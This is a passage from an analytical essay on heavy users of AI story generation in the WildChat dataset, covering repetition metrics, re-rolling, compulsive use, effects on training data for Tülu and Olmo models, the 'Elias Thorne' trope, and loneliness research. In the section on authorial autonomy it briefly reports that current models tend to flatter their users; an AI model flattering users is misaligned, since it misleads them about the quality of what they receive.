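repetition rate = 1 − (groups of similar opening prompts ÷ fiction conversations)

Someone whose ten conversations fall into three groups has a rate of 70%. The average rate was 42% for the 4,413 people with at least two fiction conversations, 69% for the top 2% of them (88 people) and 85% for the ten most prolific.

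Even at 85%, there is roughly one new group for every seven conversations, so a person with 2,000 conversations would have about 300 groups, not one story repeated over and over. The childbirth user may be unusual, even among the top ten, in returning so often to one scene.

The comparison with ordinary users is weaker than it looks, because the formula allows higher scores for people with more conversations. Every user has at least one group, so a user with *n* conversations can score at most 1 − 1/*n*. That limit is 50% for two conversations, 90% for ten and 99.9% for 775. Someone who asked for exactly the same story twice therefore scores 50%, well below the power users' average.

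The size of this effect depends on how many people had two conversations, how many had three, and so on, which Gupta and colleagues do not report. If those counts follow the Pareto curve that roughly fits their other figures, the average limit is about 70% for people with at least two conversations and about 99% for the power users. Ordinary users would then have reached about 60% of their limit and power users about 70%, a gap of about 10 percentage points instead of 27.

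The limit is only part of the problem, because the expected repetition rate also rises with the number of conversations. Someone who picks at random from 200 favourite premises each time would have an expected rate of practically zero after two conversations and about 75% after 800, even though their taste hadn't changed. A fairer test would draw the same number of conversations from each user, say ten at random, and compare the repetition rates.

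Another flaw works in the opposite direction and could make the figure for ordinary users much too high. The researchers merged two addresses into one user when they had sent similar prompts, so almost by definition, every merged user has repeated something. Someone who asked for different stories from two addresses would still count as two people, and both might be left out of the calculation for having only one conversation each. Merging reduced the count by 2,865, so up to 2,865 of the 4,413 people could be merged users. In the extreme case, where there were that many and each had only two conversations, they would supply about 32 of the 42 percentage points.

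The repetition rate also depends on how a researcher counts prompts that resemble no others. DBSCAN, the clustering program, leaves these prompts outside every cluster, and scikit-learn, a programming library that includes DBSCAN, gives them all the same label, −1. Counting the different labels would therefore treat all of a user's one-off stories as repeats of each other. The library's example program, in the copy that Debian distributes, leaves out the −1 label when it counts clusters. Doing the same here would overstate repetition even more, because a user with no repeats would have no groups and a repetition rate of 100%.

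| Treatment of prompts outside every cluster | User with four versions of one story and six unrelated stories | User with ten unrelated stories |
|---|---|---|
| Each counts as its own group | 30% | 0% |
| All count together as one group | 80% | 90% |
| None counts as a group | 90% | 100% |

Only the first row makes sense as a measure of repetition. Gupta and colleagues may well have used that method, but the formula in their footnote doesn't make this clear. Anyone who wants to rely on the 42%, 69% and 85% should first check the code released with the paper.

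None of this casts doubt on the findings about the childbirth user or the writer of the Meredith stories, whose prompts Gupta and colleagues examined directly. But it is still uncertain whether heavy users in general were more inclined to repeat themselves or just had more opportunities to do so.

The rates also don't show that repetition is peculiar to fiction, because the paper has no comparable figure for people who used the chatbot for other things. Repetition seems to be common among them too. Hicke and Tomlinson cite work by Zhu and colleagues, who found that the opening messages of WildChat users' conversations become more alike over time. A programmer who pastes in the same instructions every morning might score as high for repetition as a fan of Natsuki.

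### Comfort and variation

Gupta and colleagues think that many of these people enjoyed reading one version after another. They draw on Janet Murray's *Hamlet on the Holodeck*, a 1997 book about storytelling with computers. Murray used the term "multiform stories" for works that contain several incompatible versions of events, such as the film *Groundhog Day*, in which a man lives the same day repeatedly. She argued that a computer could follow many more versions than the few that a novel or film can.

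*Doki Doki Literature Club!* is a story of this kind. The player's choices often lead to the same place, and some days repeat with unsettling changes. A fan of the game would be used to replaying a scene to see what is different. Still, Murray's book makes the explanation plausible but isn't evidence for it, because she was predicting what people would like, decades before anyone typed the childbirth prompt.

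Berglund's audiobook data come closer, because they record what people did. He studied how almost half a million Swedish users of the streaming service Storytel listened to around 500 books. One person replayed Stieg Larsson's *Dragon Tattoo* novels from beginning to end, averaging more than five hours a day. In Uppsala University's *New book highlights impact of streamed reading* (2024), Berglund suggests that a familiar fictional world can be a way to relax or feel good. If so, asking for thousands of versions of one scene seems less strange, since plenty of people return to a book or series for comfort.

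However, the Storytel listener heard the same words every time. That supports familiarity as an explanation, but it is little evidence of whether people enjoy the differences between versions. The childbirth user may have liked the scene because it nearly always ended well.

Berglund's data also show that usage records can be misleading. Many sessions began late at night and ended after exactly 30 minutes or three hours because the listener had fallen asleep. Similarly, chat records show that the chatbot produced a reply, but not whether anyone read it to the end.

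*Enjoy It Again* (O'Brien, 2019) tested whether repeating an experience is as dull as people expect, in seven studies with 3,356 participants. In the first three, people visited a museum exhibit, watched a film or played a video game. Some then predicted how much they would enjoy doing it again, while others did it again. Those who repeated it enjoyed it more than the others predicted, even when they enjoyed it less than the first time. Two further studies suggested that this was because people noticed things they had missed.

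In another of the experiments, people took a short virtual walking tour of a city and then chose between seeing it again and touring a new one. According to Chicago Booth's *Time May Be the Best Treatment for Jealousy*, 92% chose the new city, and most were willing to give up part of their payment for it, 12% on average. So most people avoid repeats that they might well have enjoyed, and people who ask for the same story again may have discovered that they enjoy repeats.

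But these experiments explain a second or tenth reading of the childbirth scene much better than a thousandth, because O'Brien's participants repeated something only once or so. The underestimate was also larger for more complex material, which has more left to discover, and a 385-word scene with a stock happy ending has little. A chatbot can make up for this by adding new details to each version, though those would start repeating too after a few hundred versions.

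### Starting over until a version is right

Gupta and colleagues also consider "re-rolling", a term from role-playing games for restarting until the dice produce a good beginning. If this explanation is right, the user was looking for one satisfying version and rejected the stories from most of the conversations.

This explanation has the best support in the chats. The childbirth user kept the prompt fixed for a while and then added part of a reply to it, which suggests that the user had finally received a reply worth keeping. The arithmetic is also plausible. If one reply in 20 was good enough to build on, a user would need 20 attempts on average for each step forward, and 2,000 conversations would extend the story by about 100 steps.

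The search explanation overlaps with the pleasure explanation, since someone can enjoy searching, and a reader may like one version well enough but still want to see the next. A closer look at the records could help separate the two. A user who was searching should tend to stop repeating a prompt soon after getting a reply they went on to reuse, while a user who enjoyed the variation for its own sake should keep sending the same prompt even after a good result.

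Some of the restarts may have had a practical cause. The replies were short, so anyone who wanted a longer scene had to ask again. Some users did this by typing "continue" in the same conversation. But the early versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo could take in only about 3,000 words at a time, including their own replies, so in a longer conversation the beginning of the story would drop out. Copying the best part into a new chat was a sensible way around this.

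The short replies may also explain why the prompts break off mid-sentence. Gupta and colleagues describe this as a strategy for getting the model to continue, and the model did continue. But a reply that reaches its maximum length can stop mid-line, and a user who copied the end of that reply into the next prompt would copy the broken line too. This is a guess, but anyone could check it by comparing the last words of the prompts with the replies that came before them.

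Current models can write far more and keep far more text in context, so people should restart much less with them if length limits were the main cause. If people wanted variety, better models would give them no reason to stop.

### Whether the user could stop

Some people who generate stories say they can't control the habit. Gupta and colleagues quote a Reddit user who felt "extremely addicted to ai story generators" and had just spent a whole week on them. In the post's title, the user says they enjoy neither writing nor reading, which would be odd if the habit were a new kind of literature.

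Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, collected many more such accounts. They searched 14 Reddit forums and analysed 334 posts and comments by people who described their own chatbot use as addictive. The largest group, with 125 cases, consisted of people absorbed in fictional worlds and characters. Another 86 were attached to a chatbot as a friend or partner, and 13 couldn't stop asking it questions. (The rest fit no type clearly enough.)

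Many accounts in the fiction group sound a lot like story cycling. One person thought constantly about how to continue countless stories, and others couldn't resist trying new story prompts. Among the 83 people in this group who mentioned symptoms, two-thirds were preoccupied with the chats, a third said the chats interfered with other parts of life, and 23% had tried to cut down and failed. Shen and colleagues think people are attracted by getting exactly what they want with almost no effort. The Reddit user who couldn't stop generating gave nearly the same explanation.

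These accounts are good evidence that the problem exists, but they can't show how common it is. The researchers searched for posts about addiction and kept only those whose writers said they had the problem. People who make up stories with a chatbot every evening without any trouble have no reason to post about it. Researchers also disagree about whether "addiction" is the right word, and some critics see too little evidence of harm to use it.

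A study that did not select participants for addiction found much less problematic use. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) surveyed 114 American adults about why they used AI, and a year later about whether their use had become hard to control and was interfering with the rest of their lives. The average score for problematic use was 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. Seven people scored above the midpoint, and nobody reached 4.

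Problematic use was more strongly correlated with using AI for emotional purposes, such as managing one's feelings (0.69), than with how often people used it (0.44). Part of the difference may come from the questionnaire, because its scale for problematic use was adapted from one that includes questions about turning to the chatbot to relieve anxiety or helplessness. Suh and colleagues also measured purpose and problematic use in the same survey, so they can't tell which came first.

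The study provides little information about extreme use. Its highest option for frequency was "multiple times per day", so someone with three chats a day would be in the same category as someone with a hundred. The people who dropped out before the second survey were also more impulsive than those who stayed, and might have had more trouble.

Both studies define the problem by things that chat records don't contain, such as lost sleep, neglected work, or failed attempts to quit. Gupta and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe power users as "compulsively" generating fiction. We can't tell from the number of stories whether the childbirth user was unable to stop or had an unusual hobby and a lot of free time.

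### Whether a program sent the prompts

The most mundane explanation is that a script was sending the prompts and nobody was reading the stories. Hicke and Tomlinson found a lot of automated use in the later release of WildChat, but mostly in months after the fiction study's data end.

The user need not have used a script. Starting the story 5,000 times in six months would mean 27 times a day, and reading one average reply each time would take about 45 minutes a day. Even if all 22,381 conversations about the game belonged to this person and fell within six months, that would be 123 a day and a little over three hours of daily reading, compared with the Storytel listener's average of more than five hours.

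The way the prompts changed also suggests that a person was sending them. A simple script could copy the end of each reply into the next prompt, but it would do so every time. This user repeated a prompt for a while and then extended it, as a person judging the results would. Gupta and colleagues plotted the user's conversations by date and time of day, so readers can check for signs of a script, such as regular intervals or no breaks for sleep.

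Most likely, then, the person liked this scene, restarted it when a version disappointed or when another might be better, and slowly built on the best results. Re-rolling explains the pattern of the prompts, but the records don't show why the person cared so much about this particular scene.

### What interviews could settle

Gupta and colleagues call for interviews and surveys. An interviewer could ask whether people read each reply to the end, what makes them start again, whether they keep any of the versions, and whether they have ever tried to stop. Asking about keeping versions would be especially useful, because someone searching for the right one would probably have saved it, while someone who enjoyed the variety would have less reason to.

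Researchers can't contact WildChat's own users, but they could recruit people who use story generators now. They would need to include some who don't consider themselves addicted. Participants might be hard to find after the jokes about the childbirth stories, and the most embarrassed users would be the least likely to volunteer.

People also sometimes misjudge their own enjoyment, as O'Brien's participants did when they underestimated how much they would like a repeat. It would help if volunteers brought their chat histories, so the interviewer could point to a particular evening and ask why they ran the same prompt thirteen times.

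## What happens when AI models are trained or tested on these conversations?

Developers train other models on WildChat's conversations, so its heavy users matter beyond one free chatbot. When Zhao and colleagues introduced the dataset, they trained Llama-2 7B, a small Meta model, on it. The Allen Institute has since used WildChat in two families of its own models, Tülu and Olmo.

A model that has only learned to continue text makes a poor assistant, so developers fine-tune it on example prompts with good replies. Training adjusts the model to make those replies more probable, which means making this average as small as possible:

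loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ log P(reply | prompt)

Each of the *N* examples adds one term to the sum, so someone with 775 conversations in the training data contributes 775 terms, while someone who tried the chatbot once contributes one.

### How the Allen Institute used the chats

Fine-tuning is usually the first of several stages. In preference tuning, the model learns from pairs of replies to the same prompt, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own replies and a program scores them. The institute used WildChat in all three stages, according to its technical reports, *Tulu 3* (2024) and *Olmo 3* (2025). The figure for Olmo 3 Instruct comes from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which used the same recipe for its own models.

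| Model and stage | Examples from WildChat | All examples | WildChat's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, fine-tuning | 100,000 | 939,344 | 11% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, fine-tuning | 302,406 | about 2.1 million | 14% |
| Olmo 3 Think (7B), fine-tuning | 83,054 | 2,268,468 | 4% |
| Olmo 3 Think, preference tuning | 40,701 | 200,000 | 20% |
| Olmo 3 Think, reinforcement learning | 7,129 | 104,869 | 7% |

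The Tülu developers wanted replies from the best available model, so they took only GPT-4 conversations, of which they had 241,307. They removed empty messages and anything containing certain keywords, such as "OpenAI". They also dropped 5.4% of the conversations because they overlapped with the safety tests the developers planned to use. None of these steps limits how much one person can contribute. But the childbirth exchange that Gupta and colleagues print came from GPT-3.5, so it was excluded from Tülu 3.

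The developers fine-tuned the smallest Tülu model again without WildChat to see what the dataset contributed. The average score fell from 60.1 to 58.9. The score on AlpacaEval, a test of everyday requests, fell the most, from 12.4 to 7.5, while the safety score rose from 93.1 to 95.2. Because the developers removed all the WildChat conversations together, the experiment can't separate the heavy users' effect on the model from everyone else's.

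Olmo 3 Think's developers kept many WildChat prompts for fine-tuning but had a newer model, DeepSeek R1, write new replies. This removes GPT-3.5's prose but can leave a heavy user's requests in the training data. The developers also filtered by topic, removing requests for pictures and excess greetings.

They were stricter when they prepared the chat prompts for reinforcement learning. They found a lot of role play in WildChat and limited each character to ten instances. A footnote in *Olmo 3* lists the most common characters before the cut, in a set of 57,819 examples:

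| Character | Appearances |
|---|---|
| Natsuki | 1,284 |
| Monika | 1,243 |
| Sayori | 1,076 |
| Yuri | 957 |
| Sakura | 453 |
| MC | 424 |
| Any other character | 60 or fewer |

The first four are the girls of *Doki Doki Literature Club!*, and MC is probably the main character, whom the player controls. Sakura, who isn't in the game, is the baby in the childbirth stories. *Naruto* also has a Sakura, but if these were *Naruto* stories, Naruto himself should have appeared more than 60 times.

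The developers don't mention any user, but many of these examples very likely came from the person who later became a joke. If so, the institute's staff had come across the stories and removed nearly all of them from this part of the data about six months before the fiction study appeared.

### Drawing conversations or drawing users

Suppose a developer wants 1,000 conversations from the fiction subset. If the developer draws conversations at random, about 800 will come from the roughly 200 heaviest users and about 200 from the other 9,900. If the developer instead draws 1,000 users at random and takes one conversation from each, only about 20 will come from the heaviest users.

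There are options in between, such as removing near-duplicates or capping the number of conversations per user.

| Method | Fiction conversations left | Share from the top 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 195,271 | 80% |
| Remove near-duplicates | about 73,000 | about 66% |
| Keep at most ten per user | about 27,000 | about 7% |
| Keep one per user | 10,082 | 2% |

The two middle rows are estimates. The first uses the average repetition rates and the second uses the Pareto curve, both described earlier.

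Removing near-duplicates still leaves the heaviest users with about 48,000 conversations, far more than everyone else combined. Capping the number of conversations per user reduces their share much more, but it throws away most of the data, including stories that differ from each other. A developer who wanted variety could remove the near-duplicates first and then set a looser cap.

The choice also changes how much fiction is in a model's training data. If a developer took one conversation per user from all the English ones, the same number of training examples would include about a fifth as many stories.

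### How other researchers deal with the repeats

Researchers who use WildChat for other purposes have noticed the same problem. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025), which trains models to search for prompts that produce a given behaviour, calls the removal of near-duplicates important because a few users contribute so many similar prompts. Its method, MinHash, estimates how many short runs of words two prompts share:

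similarity = runs found in both ÷ runs found in either

When the program compares prompts by runs of five words, it removes one of any two whose similarity is above about 0.7. The first two versions of the Meredith Lexington romance score a little under 0.7, so both would probably stay. The method catches copies and light edits, but it can miss prompts that a user lengthens by a few sentences each time.

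Repeated prompts are a bigger problem for user simulators, models that learn to write the user's side of a chat so that developers can test assistants without people. A simulator trained on the raw fiction subset would learn from many requests for Natsuki. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), which trains such models, found one template in 81,196 conversations and kept 384,336 after removing near-duplicates. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) filtered out prompts that people often copy and paste, which cut 474,405 English conversations to 301,396.

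Both studies also put all of each user's chats in either the training data or the test data. If a random tenth of the chats were used for testing instead, a story with 1,000 near-copies would have about 100 of them in the test data and 900 in the training data. The simulator would then look good at predicting users even though it had mostly memorised one of them.

Some filters remove too many users. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) removed 5,777 users as "scripted", leaving 92,557. One of its rules flags anyone who has sent the same 120-character passage in eight or more messages. That rule would almost certainly flag the childbirth user and the writer of the Meredith stories, whose prompts share an opening longer than 120 characters, though both were probably people typing.

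*Would this change your answer?* (2026) used a gentler method, grouping prompts that begin with the same 100 characters and keeping up to five from each group. This limits repeated prompts whether they come from a fan or a script, but it doesn't discard everything else the fan wrote.

### Tests built from the chats

Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, can have the same problem. If a test drew its tasks at random from WildChat, a model could gain points by being good at the few things that heavy users ask for. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) largely avoided this in *WildBench*, for which they chose 1,024 tasks from more than a million conversations. A model such as GPT-4 Turbo grades the answers against a checklist written for each task.

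They first dropped very short and very long prompts, conversations of more than five turns, and anything toxic or not in English. Then they compared embeddings of the remaining prompts and discarded those with a similarity above 0.9, the cut-off Gupta and colleagues later used to find repeated stories. Finally, they kept only the last conversation from each device, so someone with thousands of conversations on one computer could supply at most one task.

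After that, three models rated how hard the tasks were, and the researchers removed those that all three rated easy. They drew 1,500 of the rest, with a mix of categories meant to resemble the original dataset's, and human reviewers cut these to 1,024. If "the original dataset" means all of WildChat's conversations, heavy users' stories still affected how many creative-writing tasks the test contains, even though almost none of their prompts are in it.

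Filtering WildChat can't make its users typical, and Hicke and Tomlinson caution that products derived from the dataset may not generalise to the average chatbot user.

### Why chatbots write about Elias Thorne

In early 2026, a software engineer named Daniel May noticed that when people asked chatbots for a story, the chatbots kept writing about a man called Elias Thorne, often a clockmaker or a lighthouse keeper. Two researchers at Cornell University looked for the cause, and WildChat is part of their explanation.

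Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, gave four models five plain requests, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times each. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini and a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of just 11 words. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1% and "Elias" in 26.5%. (They left surnames out of their count, so the study can't say how often he is called Thorne.)

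The name Elias appeared mostly in Gemini's stories, while the most common name was Mara in GPT's and Elara in Olmo's. Claude rarely used any of the three, but it titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

These words are rare in books. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent in the generated stories as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels. To find out where the words came from, Hamilton and Mimno searched Olmo 3's public training data. The original web text contained few of them. Of the 78,958 stories in the data for fine-tuning and later stages, only 3,053 contained any of the 11 words.

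About 59,000 of those 78,958 stories, or three-quarters, came from WildChat. They included a lot of fanfiction and adult material, and only about 3% contained one of the 11 words. The rate was higher in several smaller datasets, and it rose from 3.0% of the stories in fine-tuning to 8.0% in preference tuning and 10.9% in reinforcement learning. WildChat still supplied at least half of the 3,053 matching stories because it is so big. The 11 words include "baker" and "mayor", so some of these stories may have nothing to do with lighthouses.

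Hamilton and Mimno suggest that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and sex, so the models write about harmless old men in lighthouses instead. They call this speculation and leave testing it to future work.

Hamilton gave WildChat a larger role in an email to the technology site 404 Media, quoted in *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* (Cole, 2026). He said that 166 WildChat conversations contain the name Elias and use the lighthouse style, that models trained on WildChat copied the style, and that developers then used those models to write training data for newer ones. This is plausible, since developers do train models on other models' replies, as the Olmo team did with DeepSeek R1. But the paper doesn't trace such a chain, and 166 conversations are less than 0.02% of the dataset.

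Gizmodo's *Why Do Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Someone Named 'Elias Thorne'?* conflates the two accounts by presenting WildChat as a possible example of the datasets that the researchers blame for the problem. It also reports that Elias the lighthouse keeper appeared in two-thirds of the stories, which is impossible if only 26.5% mention an Elias. The two-thirds figure apparently counts stories containing any of the words "Elias", "keeper" and "lighthouse".

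On Hamilton's account, the style came from GPT-3.5 and not from the users who received it, so even if he is right, Elias isn't a case of heavy users shaping a model. The study is some evidence against a simple worry about the childbirth stories, that a model will write whatever is most common in its training data. Olmo's later training data contained far more fanfiction than lighthouses, but the model still wrote about lighthouses when asked for a story.

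That doesn't rule out subtler effects. A model might have become better at continuing a *Doki Doki* scene, or more likely to write one for a fan who hasn't asked for it, and the prompt "Write a story" wouldn't reveal either change. No published study appears to have measured how the prolific user's chats affected any model. Researchers could test this by training the same model twice, with and without that user's conversations, and asking both versions for stories in general and for scenes from the game. Olmo would be a good candidate because its training data and code are public.

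## Does fiction made on request cut readers off from other people?

Gupta and colleagues worry more about the people who read the stories than about the models trained on these chats. They think a reader who can request any story at any time may stop needing writers, and that nobody else will have read the story the reader gets. They call this speculation, but it takes up much of the essay.

### How the argument goes

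It starts from the claim that fiction has, for most of its history, been an exchange between at least two people, a writer and a reader. A footnote adds that editors, agents, spouses and friends can also be involved. Writers traditionally had more control over the story than readers, but fanfiction and self-publishing have weakened that control. Readers comment on fan stories while the author is still writing them, and some try to steer the plot. Self-publishing services such as Amazon's Kindle Direct Publishing collect detailed data on what people read and sometimes pay writers by the page read, which encourages writers to produce what readers already like.

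Gupta and colleagues see the chatbot as the next step, in which the reader has nearly all the control and there is no writer. They call such a reader a "solipsistic reader-writer", after solipsism, the philosophical idea that one can be certain only of one's own mind. They say they don't mean to describe all AI fiction this way.

Losing the human author matters only if the author was giving the reader something, and the essay relies on three other writers to argue this. In *Everything and Less*, his 2021 book about the novel in the age of Amazon, the literary scholar Mark McGurl argued that part of our interest in a novel is in "encountering the author's autonomy". An author makes decisions that the reader wouldn't have made and may not like. McGurl warned that treating the reader as a customer who is always right could "defeat the purpose of reading fiction". In a 1997 television interview,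 the novelist David Foster Wallace called fiction an "exchange between consciousnesses" that lets people talk about things they normally can't. Ted Chiang, in the essay that also argues about choices, describes art as communication between an artist and an audience, which he thinks an auto-complete program can never achieve.

A chatbot could address McGurl's complaint more easily than the others. A user could tell it to ignore requests for a happy ending, or to kill a favourite character without warning. The story would then go against the reader's wishes a little, although the reader would have asked for this and could cancel it. Gupta and colleagues also point out that current models tend to flatter their users. But no instruction would satisfy Wallace or Chiang, who want a story to come from somebody.

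### The comparison with pornography

Gupta and colleagues compare reading one's own AI fiction, including stories with no sex in them, to watching pornography. Both offer familiar genres, instant delivery, repetition and brief gratification, both cater to niche tastes, and people often enjoy both alone. In the 1990s, some critics feared that online pornography would turn desire inwards, away from other people. Gupta and colleagues quote a description of that fear as a "solipsistic collapse" and suggest that AI fiction may provoke the same anxiety.

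It makes no claim about what prolonged use of pornography does to anyone. That limit is sensible, but it means the comparison shows less. If the two practices are alike mainly in the worries they cause, we learn more about the critics than about the readers. Most of the listed features also fit detective novels, which people read alone, in bed, for familiar plots.

The comparison between chatbot stories and pornography is weakest on the essay's main concern, isolation from other people. A pornographic film has performers and a crew, so the viewer is at least watching something that other people made. A chatbot story is therefore more solitary by the essay's own standard.

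### Whether the other person really disappears

The claim about a two-person exchange is true, but with most books the exchange runs one way, from writer to reader. Fanfiction is unusual because readers do write back, and often become writers themselves. If chatbots replace human contact, someone who leaves a fan community should therefore lose much more of it than someone who would otherwise have bought a thriller.

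Other people are also present in the stories, in a way. Much of the fiction in WildChat uses characters invented by other people, and the model learned to write from the work of many authors. Gupta and colleagues say that these stories would not exist without human writers. But none of those writers was addressing the person who requested the story, so Wallace's objection still holds.

People made up stories for themselves long before chatbots. Most people daydream, and some write for years without showing anyone. Henry Darger, a hospital janitor in Chicago, wrote an illustrated fantasy of more than 15,000 pages that his landlord found shortly before Darger died in 1973. Gupta and colleagues come close to this point when they call the new kind of reading "more akin to personal fantasy". If so, the novel may be the wrong comparison. Writers lose a reader if an hour with a chatbot replaces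 reading and commenting on other fans' stories, but not if it replaces daydreaming, and the chat records can't show which one a user gave up.

The prompts also make some of these people look more like authors than customers. For example, the writer of the Meredith Lexington stories kept revising the outline, and Gupta and colleagues say that such users are arguably co-authoring the stories. Novelists also draft alone, but we don't call them solipsists because we expect them to show the book to someone eventually.

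The answer depends largely on whether WildChat's users showed anyone their stories, which nobody knows. Gupta and colleagues mention friends developing a story around one computer, or someone preparing for a tabletop role-playing game. In the data, either case would look the same as someone reading alone.

Some people do share AI fiction. Minkel (2025), in *Where the Wild Stories Are*, counted more than 5,000 works on the fanfiction site AO3 under the tag "Created Using Generative AI", and mentions fans who turn their Character.AI transcripts into stories. AO3 had nearly 15 million works at the time, so about 0.03% had the tag, which also covers using AI for translation and grammar checking. But many fans are hostile to AI, and Minkel, a journalist who covers fan culture, thinks it highly likely that most people who use it don't say so.

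A researcher could get a minimum figure for WildChat by searching AO3 for passages from the released chats, but each match would link an anonymous chat history to someone's fan account.

### Shared characters, private conversations

On Character.AI, a user writes a character and an opening line, other users find the character, and each of them plays out a separate story with it, so the site doesn't fit neatly into either kind of reading. *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, a New York University study, collected 5,761,412 of these characters from 337,863 creators, or about 17 each. It analysed 2,468 of them: 1,468 of the most popular and 1,000 chosen at random.

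Of the popular characters, 63% were set up for a romantic or otherwise intimate relationship with the user, compared with 51% of the random ones. About 39% of the popular characters came from existing games, shows and other fandoms, according to NYU Tandon's *Love, Power and Fantasy in the Age of AI Companions*. Julia Kieserman, who led the study, says there that the chatbots seem closer to fan fiction than to a replacement for companionship. Users had exchanged more than 841 million messages with one popular character, a teacher of sorcery from a Japanese manga.

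Everyone who talks to that teacher gets a private story, but the stories share a starting point, so users could compare them afterwards. Some creators even use chatbots as makeshift social media posts because the site gives them no better way to address their audience, according to *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (2025), which collected over 3 million characters.

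This is good evidence that chatbot fiction can have a social side, but the study probably makes the site look more social than it is. The researchers could collect only characters that people can open without an account, so private characters are missing. A typical character in the random sample had only two "likes" and 796 interactions. Interactions count messages, not people, so one devoted user could have sent nearly all of them. The researchers also read creators' descriptions of the characters, not the conversations.

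Fiction and companionship also overlap, since someone can enjoy a story about a mafia boss and also feel that he is good company. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, asked Character.AI users to describe their relationship with their chatbots. Among 331 people who were still using chatbots about a year later, the most common description was a supportive companion (42.3%), followed by a tool, assistant or system (40.5%).

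### Do chatbots make people lonelier?

Most research on this question is about companionship or ordinary chat, so it can only suggest what generating stories might do.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either texting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. People who saw Replika as more humanlike did report a greater effect on their dealings with family and friends, but that measure combined helpful and harmful effects.

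Guingrich and Graziano's study could easily have missed a small effect. A single comparison of two groups of about 91 people each has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations, and less chance of detecting a smaller one. The study surveyed people repeatedly, which improves those odds somewhat. Participants were also paid to use the chatbot, so they may have little in common with people who seek one out.

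*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. On average, participants ended up slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. However, everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

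People who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end of the study (a coefficient of 0.03) and socialised less (−0.05), even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to chat, and lonely people may chat more. Usage also covered a narrow range, with an average of 5.3 minutes a day and a maximum under 28, so an evening spent restarting one scene would be far outside it.

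Zhang and colleagues followed people for longer and on a service built around characters. They surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after about 12 months. People who remained more involved with chatbots spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. To estimate how much of the difference in well-being runs through time with other people, the researchers multiplied the two links:

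−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

The first number is the link between intensity of chatbot use and time spent with other people, and the second is the link between that time and well-being, both in standard deviations. Someone whose chatbot use is one standard deviation above average would therefore have well-being about a fiftieth of a standard deviation lower through these links, too little for anyone to notice.

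Even that small figure may not be an effect of chatbot use. Zhang and colleagues measured chatbot use and time spent with other people in the same follow-up survey, so they can't tell whether chatting replaced time with others or filled time people were already spending alone. They also lost 63% of their original participants.

The answer depends largely on what the chatbot replaces. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes research in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger, and better than watching YouTube or writing a journal. In another study it covers, texting a randomly chosen person every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot, though the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. Another review, *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, concludes that researchers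 have documented people in some groups replacing human contact with chatbots but have not yet measured the effect across a population.

The worry is therefore reasonable for some heavy users, but these studies don't show that chatbots isolate people in general. Nobody knows whether using chatbots for stories isolates people more or less than using them for companionship.

### What fan writers object to

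In April 2025, a fanfiction writer complained on Reddit about one of her most devoted readers. For years, she had been publishing an instalment of a long story every two weeks while studying for a graduate degree and working part-time as an intern. The reader had been putting each chapter into ChatGPT to get a version of the next one while waiting. The writer said this "hurt my chest" and called the AI "insulting and violating".

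Gupta and colleagues present this as a reader choosing immediacy over human connection, perhaps without realising it. That seems only half right, because the reader was still waiting for the real chapter. If anything, the ChatGPT versions showed how much the reader wanted more of this writer's story. It was the writer who felt cut off, and a theory about lonely readers does little to explain her experience.

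Minkel mentions many other anecdotes about impatient readers who give unfinished stories to a chatbot, and quotes an anonymous Tumblr message: "Maybe if people updated more we wouldn't turn to ai." She also reports that fandom has been gaining readers while losing people who make things, which would leave more readers waiting on fewer writers.

Minkel's own objection differs from the one in the essay. She thinks people who let a chatbot write their fanfiction are "outsourcing" the part that makes them fans, because the point of writing it is to spend time with the characters. She values sharing too, but one of the pleasures she lists is having "no reader to satisfy but ourselves", so she is fine with fans writing alone as long as they do the writing. By that standard, the user who spent months adding to the childbirth story is harder to judge than someone who asks for a finished story and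 posts it.

AI has also made people in these communities suspicious of each other. *Our Survey on Creativity, Writing, and Reading in the Age of AI* (Mizrach, 2026) covers 5,202 people, many of them from fan-writing communities. Nearly half worried that others might mistake their work for AI. Some had stopped posting or now shared stories only with people they trusted, and others said they avoided dashes or added deliberate mistakes to seem human. The survey's publisher, Ellipsus, markets itself as a writing tool without AI and recruited respondents through social media, so the percentages are weak evidence about writers in general.

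One respondent described enjoying a wonderful story and then finding a note at the end saying AI had written it. The disappointment was "gut wrenching". The words hadn't changed, so this reader had lost the belief that a person wrote them. This directly supports Wallace and Chiang, at least for some readers. But WildChat's users knew from the start that no person was writing to them, and many came back.

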